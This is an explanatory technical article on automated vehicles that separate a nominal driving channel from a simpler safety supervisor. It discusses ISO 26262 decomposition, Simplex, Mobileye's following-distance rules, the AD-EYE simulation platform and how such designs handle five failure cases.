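# Separate nominal and safety channels in automated vehicles: the supervisor pattern and its variants

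## Why give an automated vehicle a second channel for safety?

An automated vehicle with separate nominal and safety channels has two chains of sensing, computing and planning. The nominal channel has the full set of abilities and drives the vehicle when nothing is wrong. The safety channel is usually simpler, and it detects failures of the nominal channel, brings the vehicle to a safe state after one, or does both. A monitor is a function that checks whether another channel is healthy or its planned motion is safe. A fallback is a function that drives the vehicle to a safe state after a failure. A selector is the switch that determines which channel's commands reach the steering, brakes and drive. A takeover here means that control passes from the nominal to the safety channel, not that a human takes the wheel.

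If the main computer of a driverless car fails, the car cannot leave the rest to a driver, as an ordinary car with lane keeping could. Suppose this happens at 120 km/h in the left lane of a motorway, in a country that drives on the right. If the car simply cuts its power, it will roll to a stop in the fastest lane, or may leave the lane if the road bends first. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) names the left lane and the tunnel as places where just stopping could be highly risky. To reach the shoulder instead, something on board must keep driving for a short time, which means sensing what is beside and behind the car, planning a path across, and steering and braking along it.

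How much of the system must keep working after a failure depends on whether a person is ready to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). At level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when asked, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. At level 4, the system must handle its own failures. Unlike level 5, both levels are limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the function for, such as slow freeway traffic in fair weather.

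A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which the risk of a crash is acceptably low. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there, which may be a stop in lane or a longer move to the shoulder. SAE International treats everyday driving and fallback, a term that also covers a human's response, as distinct functions, and notes that being able to perform one does not necessarily mean being able to perform the other. In one of its examples, a level 4 system loses a computing module and engages a redundant one to reach the minimal risk condition.

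A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a failure. A fail-silent system stops producing output, which keeps wrong commands from reaching the brakes and steering. A fail-operational system keeps working, even if only in reduced form. Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch observe in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems* that fail-safe design was often enough when a driver could take control immediately. They say that level 3 automation needs fail-operational behaviour for a limited time, and that from level 4 on the design can no longer rely on a driver. These terms can apply to different layers of the same car. For example, the main computer can be fail-silent while the car as a whole is fail-safe. On a motorway, however, the car is fail-safe only if some part of it remains operational long enough to bring it to a safe state.

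A simple safety channel is conceivable because the manoeuvre is short. An airliner that loses a flight computer over the ocean has to fly on for hours, but a car can usually reach a minimal risk condition in far less time than its journey takes, so its designers can sacrifice the journey to safety, as Törngren and colleagues point out. Stopping reduces availability, the share of time in which the vehicle can continue its journey under automation. A car that pulls over at every doubtful signal is of little use as a taxi, and every stop on a shoulder carries some risk.

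### Faults, insufficiencies and two standards

A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown at an unpredictable moment, such as a flipped memory cell or a cracked solder joint. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen and put a second component beside the first. A systematic fault is a design mistake, often in the software, that is present in every car of the series and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions recur. With a functional insufficiency, the system has no fault and works as built, but the function is not good enough for the situation, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in glare. Törngren and colleagues, who call these insufficiencies "performance limitations", add the behaviour of other road users as another source of danger. They expect a healthy nominal channel to handle it as part of ordinary driving.

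The international standard ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers random hardware faults and systematic faults. Its scope, as given in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), is hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and it expressly excludes their nominal performance. A second international standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, which include gaps in the specification and shortfalls in component performance, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). A maker needs both standards because acceptable safety, according to the introduction to ISO (2022), depends on the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. Work on a new part 2 of ISO 26262 began in October 2024 and work on a new edition of ISO 21448 in October 2025, according to the project pages of the German standards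 body, DIN's *Road vehicles*.

The distinction between faults and insufficiencies matters for a second channel because they call for different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes that faults are independent of the traffic, so a chip is as likely to fail on an empty road as on a crowded one. Törngren and colleagues argue that insufficiencies commonly depend on the situation, so a vehicle that encounters the limitation is likely to encounter the hazard too. For example, a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian in glare fails only when a pedestrian is in the glare, so none of these failures is harmless. Engineers can also remove or tolerate a fault, whereas some insufficiency always remains. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because reviewers cannot inspect a trained network as they would code, and because the network learns from examples, there is no written requirement to test it against.

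### Splitting a high integrity level

ISO 26262 grades safety functions by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) explains that the level expresses how critical a function is and determines the safety requirements on its design and development. Functions below A are graded QM, for quality management, and a company's ordinary development process is enough for them. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation comes up and how well a driver could control it. A driverless car has no driver to control the situation, so its main driving function is likely to be graded D. Törngren and colleagues find it hard to see how current practice could assure something so complex to that level.

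As an alternative, the standard allows decomposition, in which engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself, and assign them to separate parts of the system. One or both parts may then carry a lower level than the original requirement. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a secondary summary, lists the permitted pairs for a level D requirement as C with A, B with B, and D with QM.

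The pair of D and QM shows the economic motive most clearly. Suppose the car must not follow a path into an occupied lane. The planner that finds a good path through traffic is large, changes with every software release and may contain neural networks. A checker that rejects paths into an occupied lane is much smaller. If the checker and whatever acts on its output can meet the requirement without relying on the planner, the company applies the expensive level D process to that small part and develops the planner by ordinary means. Törngren and colleagues describe the same arrangement, in which the monitor is responsible for detecting a violation, so the nominal channel can have a lower level.

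These savings depend on the two channels being independent. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), if engineers cannot assign the two requirements to sufficiently independent elements, both requirements inherit the original level. The company then has to develop two channels to level D instead of one, which adds work instead of saving it. The checker must also be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, even if it runs on separate hardware. A checker that looks only at lane boundaries cannot keep the car from hitting pedestrians, so it cannot justify a lower level for the planner on that requirement.

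Decomposition concerns systematic failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), a paper by participants in the standard's development, makes clear that the method is not meant to lower hardware levels with respect to random faults, and adds that companies have applied it in some ways that do not fit its intent. One cannot multiply two modest failure probabilities and claim that the result satisfies level D. A further limit for driverless cars follows from the motorway case. A checker that blocks bad commands can satisfy "do not steer into an occupied lane", but "keep steering" requires a fallback.

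### Why not simply install the main channel twice?

Duplication helps with availability, since one copy can keep running when the other's hardware fails. But Törngren and colleagues give three reasons why it is not enough to ensure safety.

If nobody can show that one copy of a very complex system is safe enough, installing a second copy does not solve that assurance problem.

Two supposedly independent channels can also fail from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. Two copies of the same program given the same input will make the same mistake. Channels can also fail together because they share hardware. Philip Koopman's *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* gives the example of two aircraft engines on one fuel pump, and lists shared power supplies, clocks and silicon as the equivalents in electronics. Separate teams can write separate versions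 of the software to try to avoid identical mistakes, but it is unclear how much this helps. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (2000) that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendation, and the aviation software standard DO-178B discourages the practice as a primary tool because its effect is hard to quantify.

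Diversity also makes disagreement between the channels harder to handle. Heinrich and colleagues note that a simple parallel pair can detect that something has failed but cannot determine which unit is at fault. A third unit and a majority vote can, at extra cost. Driving adds a further difficulty because two planners may disagree even when both are working correctly. For example, one may plan to pass a stopped van on the left while the other plans to brake behind it. Both plans are safe, but a mixture of the two might not be.

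A simple second component avoids part of this, and there is a small model that suggests how much. It comes from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises in seminar slides. The probability that a program works without failure over a time *t* is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where *C* is the program's logical complexity (roughly, how many cases someone must check to verify it), *E* is the effort its developers spend on it, and *k* is a constant. For illustration, set *kt* to 1 and the total effort to 10. A single program of complexity 1 that receives the whole budget fails with a probability of about 9.5%. Now divide the budget equally between two such programs, and add a perfect test that switches to the second when the first goes wrong. Each program alone is worse than before and fails with a probability of 18%, but both fail together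 with a probability of only 3.3%. Finally, let the second program do just the critical part of the job, at a tenth of the complexity. It fails with a probability of 2%, and the pair with 0.36%.

In this example, a simple partner is about nine times better than an equally complex one for the same money. This result assumes a perfect test and independent failures, and according to Foo, Sha conceded that such assumptions are not easy to realise. In a car, the monitor serves as this test, and no perfect monitor exists.

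### Two ancestors

Embedded-systems engineers have long used a monitor-actuator pair, in which one computer, called the actuator, does the control work and a second, the monitor, checks it. Koopman's *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014) uses an electronic throttle as its example. The actuator computes how far to open the throttle. The monitor reads the same inputs, including the brake pedal, and checks whether the actuator is still processing data at regular intervals and whether the throttle command is reasonable given the pedals. If either check fails, the monitor resets the actuator or closes the throttle. The monitor can be simpler than the actuator because judging whether a command is reasonable is easier than computing the best one.

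Koopman requires the monitor to run on separate hardware, so that an error in the actuator cannot corrupt it. The monitor must also be able to act without the actuator's help, for instance through a hardware reset line, because a program that has already gone wrong may not carry out a request to restart. The pair works well for a throttle because a closed throttle is safe enough. In the left lane of a motorway, however, no fixed position of the controls is safe for long, and the pattern provides no replacement for the computer it shuts down.

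Sha's Simplex architecture, from the same 2001 paper, fills that gap with a second controller. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and decision logic switches to a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. The principle is easiest to see in a sorting example from Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have verified. The fast program can rearrange the list but not alter its items, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

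A car or an aircraft is harder, because often no check can establish whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead proposes a weaker test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover if the machine executed the command. If it couldn't, the logic rejects the command. Otherwise, the logic accepts the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct.

Engineers first write down the limits the machine must never exceed, such as a maximum engine speed. These limits enclose a set of admissible states, but switching to the simple controller at the edge of that set would be too late. A car at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 75 metres to stop, so at 60 metres from a wall it is still in an admissible state but can no longer avoid the crash. The states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without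 breaking a limit form the recovery region, and the switch has to happen before the machine leaves it. For systems with suitable mathematics, Sha's method computes this region as the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that does not grow while the simple controller is running, so a machine inside the ellipsoid stays inside and settles at its target.

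Sha's group tried this on a physical inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. According to Foo, anyone could submit control software over the web, bugs included, and the system took back control before the rod fell. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. Sha also cites a flight guidance system certified only to level C, the middle level, that steers an autopilot certified to level A, the highest. Carmakers hope to gain something close to this from decomposition.

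Simplex suits road vehicles less well because the simple controller's recovery region has to be known at design time. Physics determines that region for a pendulum or an aircraft in free air, but on a motorway it also depends on what the lorry in the next lane does. Törngren and colleagues present their safety supervisor, which combines a monitor and a fallback in one safety channel, as an extension of Simplex that relaxes this "closed world assumption".

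### Five test failures

Five failures of the driverless car on the motorway bring out the differences between two-channel designs, because each one gets past a different safeguard.

- (a) The nominal computer goes silent. It loses power or crashes, and no new commands arrive. This is the easiest failure to detect, but the car still needs someone or something to drive it, and in the meantime the steering may stay at the last angle it received.

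- (b) A software fault makes the nominal computer output a plausible but dangerous path. The path is smooth, arrives on time and leads into an occupied lane. The computer's self-checks find nothing wrong.

- (c) The nominal channel misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken. Someone steps out from behind a stranded car in low sun. The person is absent from the channel's world model, its internal picture of the road, the objects on it and how they will move, so the path through that spot is faultless by the channel's own measure.

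- (d) The safety channel fails unnoticed. The car drives on normally, and the loss comes to light only when a takeover is necessary. How likely this is depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failures that its self-checks detect. Koopman compares it to a twin-engined aircraft whose crew must learn of the first engine failure at once, so that they can land before the second.

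- (e) One cause hits both channels. A common power supply drops out, spray covers both sets of sensors, or the same faulty map misleads both planners.

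## How does a safety supervisor watch the nominal channel and decide to take over?

Törngren and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology divide an automated vehicle into two parts. The platform is the steering, brakes, drive, power supply and their basic electronics. The "autonomous driving intelligence" is the computers, sensors and communication links that replace the driver. They assume that a carmaker can make the platform largely fault-tolerant, for instance with backup steering, though they exclude some failures, such as a flat tyre. They also assume that the platform reports its own condition. The driving intelligence is therefore the part that needs a second channel, which in their design is the supervisor, with its monitor and fallback.

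### Three control loops

The nominal channel runs one control loop and the supervisor runs two. Each loop senses, analyses, plans and executes, using stored knowledge such as maps and models of how vehicles move.

On a motorway, the nominal channel detects and locates the surrounding vehicles, predicts how they will move in the near term and estimates the current risk. From this it computes a driving envelope, the range of motion in which the risk is acceptable, and updates it as the traffic moves. To plan its motion, the channel first chooses a behaviour, such as changing to the left lane. It then computes a path that avoids obstacles and that the car can physically follow, and converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, which the platform carries out.

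The supervisor's two loops share a set of sensors and a simplified world model. The monitor loop assesses the nominal channel and the traffic, and operates the selector when it detects a critical error. The fallback loop, a reduced version of the nominal loop, continuously analyses the surroundings and plans a minimal risk manoeuvre, even though the selector does not pass on its commands during normal driving. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second, so a fallback that first had to start up and locate the neighbouring vehicles would act late.

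Törngren and colleagues want the supervisor's sensors to be independent of the nominal channel's and highly reliable for the short time a manoeuvre takes. They suggest developing these sensors from those in today's active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking. Both channels still act through the same brakes and steering, so the design depends on a fault-tolerant platform.

### Signals between the channels

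The nominal channel sends three sets of data to the supervisor, the platform reports to both channels, and one optional signal runs from the supervisor to the nominal channel:

- Sensor status and diagnostics, meaning the condition of the nominal channel's sensors and any errors its self-checks have found. In some configurations the supervisor also receives part of the sensor data.
- The objects in the nominal world model, with their positions, speeds and expected intentions.
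- The near-term path, together with its purpose, for example that the nominal channel has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre.
- Platform status, meaning what the steering, brakes and drive can currently do.
- The supervisor's "live signal", a sign that it is still running.

Both channels also send driving commands to the selector. The monitor controls it directly, so a takeover does not require the nominal channel's cooperation.

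The object list and the planned path let the monitor compare the nominal channel's view of the road with its own, but they can also pass the nominal channel's errors to the monitor. If the monitor used the nominal object list instead of its own sensors, neither channel would detect a pedestrian missing from the list.

If the supervisor fails and its live signal stops, the nominal channel can bring the car to a minimal risk condition while that channel still works. This saves the carmaker the cost of a second supervisor. However, a supervisor with a misaligned radar may keep sending the signal, so Törngren and colleagues also require the supervisor to detect its own errors.

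### Six design principles

Six principles guided these choices. The driving intelligence must have no single point of failure. If the supervisor fails, the car must go to a minimal risk condition. The design must allow versions that balance cost, safety and availability differently. The supervisor should be deterministic and transparent, which favours algorithms built on physical models over learned ones. The two channels should not share causes of failure. Their designs should be coherent, so that the supervisor takes over whenever necessary and at no other time.

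When the supervisor fails, the car must stop even if the nominal channel is working, because nothing would catch that channel's next failure. This rule reduces the car's availability. A taxi company that cannot accept such stops can pay for a redundant supervisor, one of the variants the design allows.

Independence and coherence are hard to achieve together, because channels that differ enough not to fail together are also more likely to disagree about a harmless situation. For example, if the nominal channel predicts that a merging car will slow down, but the supervisor's simpler model assumes that it will keep its speed, the supervisor might interrupt an ordinary merge.

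### Who handles which hazard

Törngren and colleagues assign each source of danger to a channel. The table below condenses theirs by combining hardware and systematic faults, which they assign the same way. "Open" marks the cells they left for further study.

| Source of danger | Nominal channel | Supervisor | Measures at design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other traffic and external events | Detects and handles | None | Determine how to estimate risk |
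| Platform faults | Detects and handles | None | Build in detection and handling |
| Faults in the nominal channel | Internal error detection | Safety constraints | Ensure independence; remove design faults as far as practical |
| Faults in the supervisor | Notes a missing live signal | Internal error detection | Choose redundancy to suit the requirements; follow best practice |
| Common-cause failures | None | None | Follow best practice; avoid harmful interactions |
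| Insufficiencies of the nominal channel | Open | Open, possibly safety constraints | Possibly add functions like those of active safety systems |
| Insufficiencies of the supervisor | Open | Open | Minimise false alarms and missed objects |

No channel is responsible for common-cause failures while the car is driving, so protection against them depends entirely on work done before the car leaves the factory.

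The open cells concern functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken. A supervisor with simpler and more defensive perception could catch some of the nominal channel's misses, for example by braking for any solid object ahead without first identifying it. But this defensiveness also produces false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which presents an architecture for handling insufficiencies, describes a case in which a ghost object in the safety channel's world model triggers a harsh and unnecessary emergency manoeuvre, reducing both safety and availability. Törngren and colleagues conclude that the supervisor probably cannot overcome all of the nominal channel's insufficiencies.

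The table assigns platform faults to the nominal channel alone, but the text also lists critical platform errors among the conditions for a takeover. This leaves some doubt about which channel should drive a car with, say, a failing brake circuit.

### Internal and external safety constraints

The monitor decides whether to take over by checking two sets of conditions. The first set, the internal safety constraints, concerns the health of the nominal channel and the platform. If the nominal channel reports an error, the supervisor takes over directly. Because a faulty computer may not report its own errors, the monitor also tests whether the sensing, analysis and planning functions behave as expected. For example, it can compare the nominal channel's intended path with the path observed by the supervisor's sensors. If the plan was to stay in the middle of the lane but the car is drifting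 towards the line, something has gone wrong between the planner and the wheels.

External safety constraints set the boundary of acceptable driving scenarios, whatever is happening inside the computers. Törngren and colleagues describe a scenario by two functions of time. One, *m*, gives the monitored states, which include the surrounding traffic, and the other, *c*, gives the behaviour of the car itself. A scenario is acceptable as long as

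R̂(m, Δt) < R_max

where *R̂* is the estimated risk over the next *Δt* seconds, *R_max* is the highest acceptable risk, and *Δt* is a reasonable time to react. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. The constraint uses the history of the scene because a snapshot can mislead. A lorry two metres to the side is ordinary traffic if it has kept to its lane, and a danger if it has been moving closer for the past two seconds. It uses estimated risk because a car cannot stop at once and other drivers are unpredictable.

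Internal and external constraints cover gaps in each other. Internal constraints can detect a fault before the car does anything dangerous, but nobody can guarantee that they will detect every error in something as complex as the nominal channel. If they miss a fault and the car begins to follow too closely, an external constraint can still detect the unsafe distance, whatever the cause. External constraints come mostly from requirements and hazard analysis at design time, when no team can list every dangerous scenario. An internal constraint can detect a crashed planner even in a scenario that nobody listed. A general risk estimate, which the supervisor computes while the car is driving, also compensates for some of the missing scenarios.

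An error gets past both sets if it leaves no trace inside the nominal channel and the supervisor also underestimates the risk outside. Functional insufficiencies are likely candidates because the nominal channel is working as built. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an anomaly monitor meant to detect some of them from inside the channel by looking for objects unlike those in the perception system's training data. When it finds one, the vehicle switches to a deterministic perception path without machine learning. The monitor may still miss an ordinary pedestrian in glare, since pedestrians are common in training data.

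### When the danger comes from other traffic

Suppose a lorry suddenly swerves towards the car, and the estimated risk exceeds the maximum although every component is working properly. Törngren and colleagues want the nominal channel to respond with its own minimal risk manoeuvre, because it has the better sensors, predictions and manoeuvres. The supervisor should take over only if the nominal channel fails to perform the manoeuvre or violates an internal constraint while performing it.

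In ordinary traffic, they take the same risk reading, one above the maximum, to mean that the nominal channel contains an undetected error and the supervisor should take over, because a healthy channel would have kept the risk lower. The monitor therefore has to work out whether the danger arose outside the car or inside the nominal channel. The near-term path helps because it includes the purpose of the planned manoeuvre, which shows whether the nominal channel has begun to respond.

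Törngren and colleagues give no deadline for that response. If the supervisor waits too long, its fallback may take over when no manoeuvre can resolve the situation. Acting too soon, however, interrupts the more capable channel halfway through an evasive manoeuvre.

### Worked example: the distance to the car in front

Törngren and colleagues name driving too close to the vehicle in front as a hazardous event, and it is simple enough to calculate. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, includes a formula for the minimum distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives the rules from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for the reasonable mistakes of others. The paper aims for a car that never causes a crash rather than for absolute safety,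 because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to rule out a crash.

The formula considers a bad case. The car in front, travelling at speed *v_f*, brakes as hard as *b_max* until it stops. The car behind, travelling at *v_r*, needs a response time *ρ* before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b_min* or harder. The initial gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

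d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b_min* = 4 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56 metres. The minimum distance is about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

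The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes a single value and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 79 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 39 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 60 m |
| Front car could stop on the spot | 135 m |

If the supervisor uses the first row, it classifies a gap of 60 metres as dangerous, although this is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. If the road is dry and the rear car can in fact brake at 6 m/s², it would stop with about 21 metres to spare even if the car in front braked at 8 m/s², so a takeover at 60 metres would be unnecessary.

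Suppose the engineers set *b_min* to 6 m/s² to avoid such takeovers, and worn tyres later limit the rear car's braking to 4 m/s². At a gap of 45 metres the monitor detects no violation, because its minimum safe gap is 39 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 60 km/h. No choice of parameters removes both errors, because the monitor has no exact value for how hard either car can brake.

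Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this trade-off in choosing how hard to assume the front car might brake. Assuming very hard braking covers more of the cases that can occur, but at the extreme the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulation to set reasonable values, which may differ for wet or icy roads and for human and automated drivers.

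Their rules also suggest a deadline for the nominal channel. If a lorry cuts in 50 metres ahead, the gap falls below the safe distance of 79 metres without any error by the nominal channel. Under the rules, the situation is then dangerous, and the proper response is to brake at *b_min* or harder once the response time is over, and to keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A supervisor could therefore wait until the response time is over and take over only if the nominal channel has not begun to brake.

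This wait means the car needs more distance. If the nominal channel has 0.5 seconds to respond and the supervisor needs another 0.5 seconds to detect the omission and brake, the total response time is 1 second. The car must then keep a distance of 103 metres in normal driving, 24 metres more than before, so that the fallback can still stop it in time.

A car that always gives the proper response will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than *b_max* nor reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction: each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, in a safe gap or a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the rules for machine-assisted verification and adds a theorem for two cars that approach each other in the same lane and must both brake.

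Such proofs assume that the distance and both speeds are correct. If the car in front is missing from the world model, there is no distance to check. The safety channel in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) therefore adds a perception monitor that checks the sensors and whether their data is plausible. In the paper's experiments, this monitor reliably detected errors in speed and position large enough to matter for safety. A planning monitor based on the Mobileye rules can then use worst-case values for the doubtful quantities.

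### How far the evidence goes

Törngren and colleagues call their work a position paper and a problem formulation. They built nothing and ran no experiments. They report many lengthy discussions about which function belongs in which channel, but they think the main difficulty is deriving constraints that cover all relevant hazardous events. A following-distance constraint involves two cars in one lane, and a complete set would also have to cover merging, crossing pedestrians, hidden side roads and combinations of these. They expect the task to be easier in a tightly controlled operational design domain, such as a lane reserved for automated vehicles, where many traffic dangers do not arise. They did not analyze cyberattacks.

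A supervisor can avoid listing scenarios by checking whether the car can still reach a safe state. *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving* (Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson, 2020), from Volvo Autonomous Solutions and Chalmers University of Technology, develops this idea. Before the car drives, the method calculates backwards from a set of safe states to find all the states from which a fixed control law would reliably reach them despite disturbances of limited size. On the road, the monitor predicts which states the nominal command could lead to in the next step. If they all lie among the states calculated beforehand, and no other road user's predicted motion enters the safe states, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise the vehicle performs the manoeuvre that the monitor verified one step earlier. Because the vehicle always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve, safety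 at one step carries over to the next.

The permissible set resembles the recovery region of the Simplex architecture, but the monitor can enlarge or shrink it while the vehicle is moving if the disturbances differ from those in the original calculation. Kojchev and colleagues simulated a heavy vehicle at 70 km/h on a road with one bend, and the method kept it out of hazardous states even with an unsafe motion planner. The simulation did not include other traffic, which is the main difficulty in applying Simplex to cars.

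The switching logic is easier to verify. Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, built a supervisor for KTH's electric research vehicle. It is the vehicle's central software component, whereas the supervisor of Törngren and colleagues is an independent monitoring channel. It switches between planners for parking lots and roads, and orders a safe stop if satellite positioning or one of the planners fails. If the safe-stop planner fails too, it orders emergency braking. One formal requirement was that every sensor failure must eventually lead to a safe stop or an emergency stop. The team modeled the logic and checked it with SPIN, which searches a model's possible runs for violations. In simulations and real drives between two parking lots, the vehicle came to a safe stop after it lost satellite positioning.

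The result depends on the team's assumptions about the other components, and the model contains only a few types of failure. The result is evidence that a supervisor will react correctly once it has detected one of these failures, but it cannot show that the list of failures is complete.

Engineers can measure how well a monitor detects danger by treating it as a classifier that either allows each nominal command or intervenes, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) does. They can then count missed dangers and needless interventions separately. This is difficult on the road, because a successful intervention prevents the accident that would have shown it was necessary. One remedy the paper describes is to record simulated drives and replay them with the monitor switched on.

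Needless takeovers matter more if the car cannot resume its journey afterwards. Törngren and colleagues mention returning control to the nominal channel only as a possible extension. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports simulations in which a monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed safe without it, and its method does not permit a return to normal operation. After a recovery manoeuvre, the driving software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) assesses the nominal planner's new proposals and resumes normal driving once one passes. If none does, it plans another recovery, and it brakes if it finds no acceptable path. This works after a passing difficulty in traffic, but one acceptable proposal is weak evidence that the nominal channel is working properly again after a computer fault.

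### AD-EYE and the permissive envelope

*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) implements the supervisor architecture in a simulation platform of the same name. The nominal channel is Autoware, an open-source driving program, which receives simulated sensor data with realistic effects of light, weather and hidden objects. The safety channel divides the area around the car into cells and rates the safety of each, giving poor ratings to cells with oncoming vehicles, buildings or trees. It can always override the nominal channel. If it determines that the car's behaviour could become unsafe, it disconnects the nominal channel and triggers a safe stop.

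Engineers can inject faults such as dead camera pixels or driving-software errors into this simulation, and run the same scenarios with different sensors or speeds. Mohan and Törngren used it to refine some safety requirements and to check design assumptions, such as the field of view certain sensors need. They describe the results as preliminary.

Unlike a real safety channel, the platform's safety channel receives the true positions of all objects directly from the simulator, so it never misses a pedestrian or brakes for an object that isn't there. The platform can therefore show what a takeover would achieve if the supervisor's perception were perfect, but not how often a supervisor with real sensors would take over wrongly or too late.

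*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed version of AD-EYE. Channel 1 is the nominal channel, channel 2a is the monitor, and channel 2b is the fallback, which uses simplified perception and paths that engineers have validated in advance. The monitor and the fallback are structurally independent, whereas the original supervisor's two loops share their sensors and world model. Two identical selectors work in parallel, so the brakes and steering stay connected if one selector fails.

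Channel 2a continuously updates a permissive envelope, the limits within which channel 1 may drive freely. These could include a minimum following distance. If channel 1 breaks them, the selectors switch to channel 2b. The monitor can stop a safe nominal channel if the envelope is too narrow, or let a dangerous command through if it is too wide.

In this form of AD-EYE, the monitor (channel 2a) checks only channel 1 and has no authority over the fallback (channel 2b). Drago and colleagues class an unsafe path from channel 2b after a takeover as a catastrophic failure. Designers therefore have to make the fallback trustworthy enough in advance, which is one reason to keep it simple and restrict it to validated paths.

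### The five test failures

(a) The nominal computer goes silent. The original supervisor handles this well. The nominal channel's diagnostics, object list and path stop arriving, which violates an internal constraint, and the fallback already has a manoeuvre ready. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to confirm the silence, the car travels less than 7 metres at 120 km/h before the switch. AD-EYE responds the same way, by switching from channel 1 to channel 2b.

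(b) The nominal computer sends a plausible path into an occupied lane. Its self-checks find no error, so the outcome depends on the supervisor's own view of the neighbouring car. The monitor can compare the planned path with the objects that its own sensors detect and take over before the car leaves its lane. This is harder if a fault corrupts the transmitted path and the monitor can only observe the car's motion. Suppose the cars are 1.6 metres apart and the gap closes at 1 metre per second. With a *Δt* of 1 second, the monitor reacts after 0.6 seconds, which leaves the fallback 1 second to steer back. A longer *Δt* would give the fallback more time but cause more false alarms in dense traffic. In AD-EYE, the monitor accepts the path if the envelope is too wide.

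(c) The nominal channel misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken, so internal diagnostics report no fault. This is one of the open cells in the responsibility table. If the supervisor has a radar or laser scanner that low sun does not affect, its risk estimate may rise in time for it to brake. If its sensors also miss the person, or if engineers have made the supervisor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the car drives on. AD-EYE's simulated safety channel would always detect the pedestrian, but only because it receives the true positions.

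(d) The safety channel fails unnoticed. If the supervisor stops completely, the missing live signal alerts the nominal channel, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition. If the supervisor keeps running with a blind sensor, only its internal error detection can reveal the fault, and faults outside its diagnostic coverage go undetected. In AD-EYE, according to Drago and colleagues, a healthy channel 1 performs the minimal risk manoeuvre if channel 2b is lost. If channel 2a is lost, there is no envelope to check channel 1 against, and the car performs a stored manoeuvre that reaches a safe state only with a certain probability. If channel 2a keeps running but its envelope is too wide, the fault has no immediate effect but becomes dangerous when channel 1 makes a mistake.

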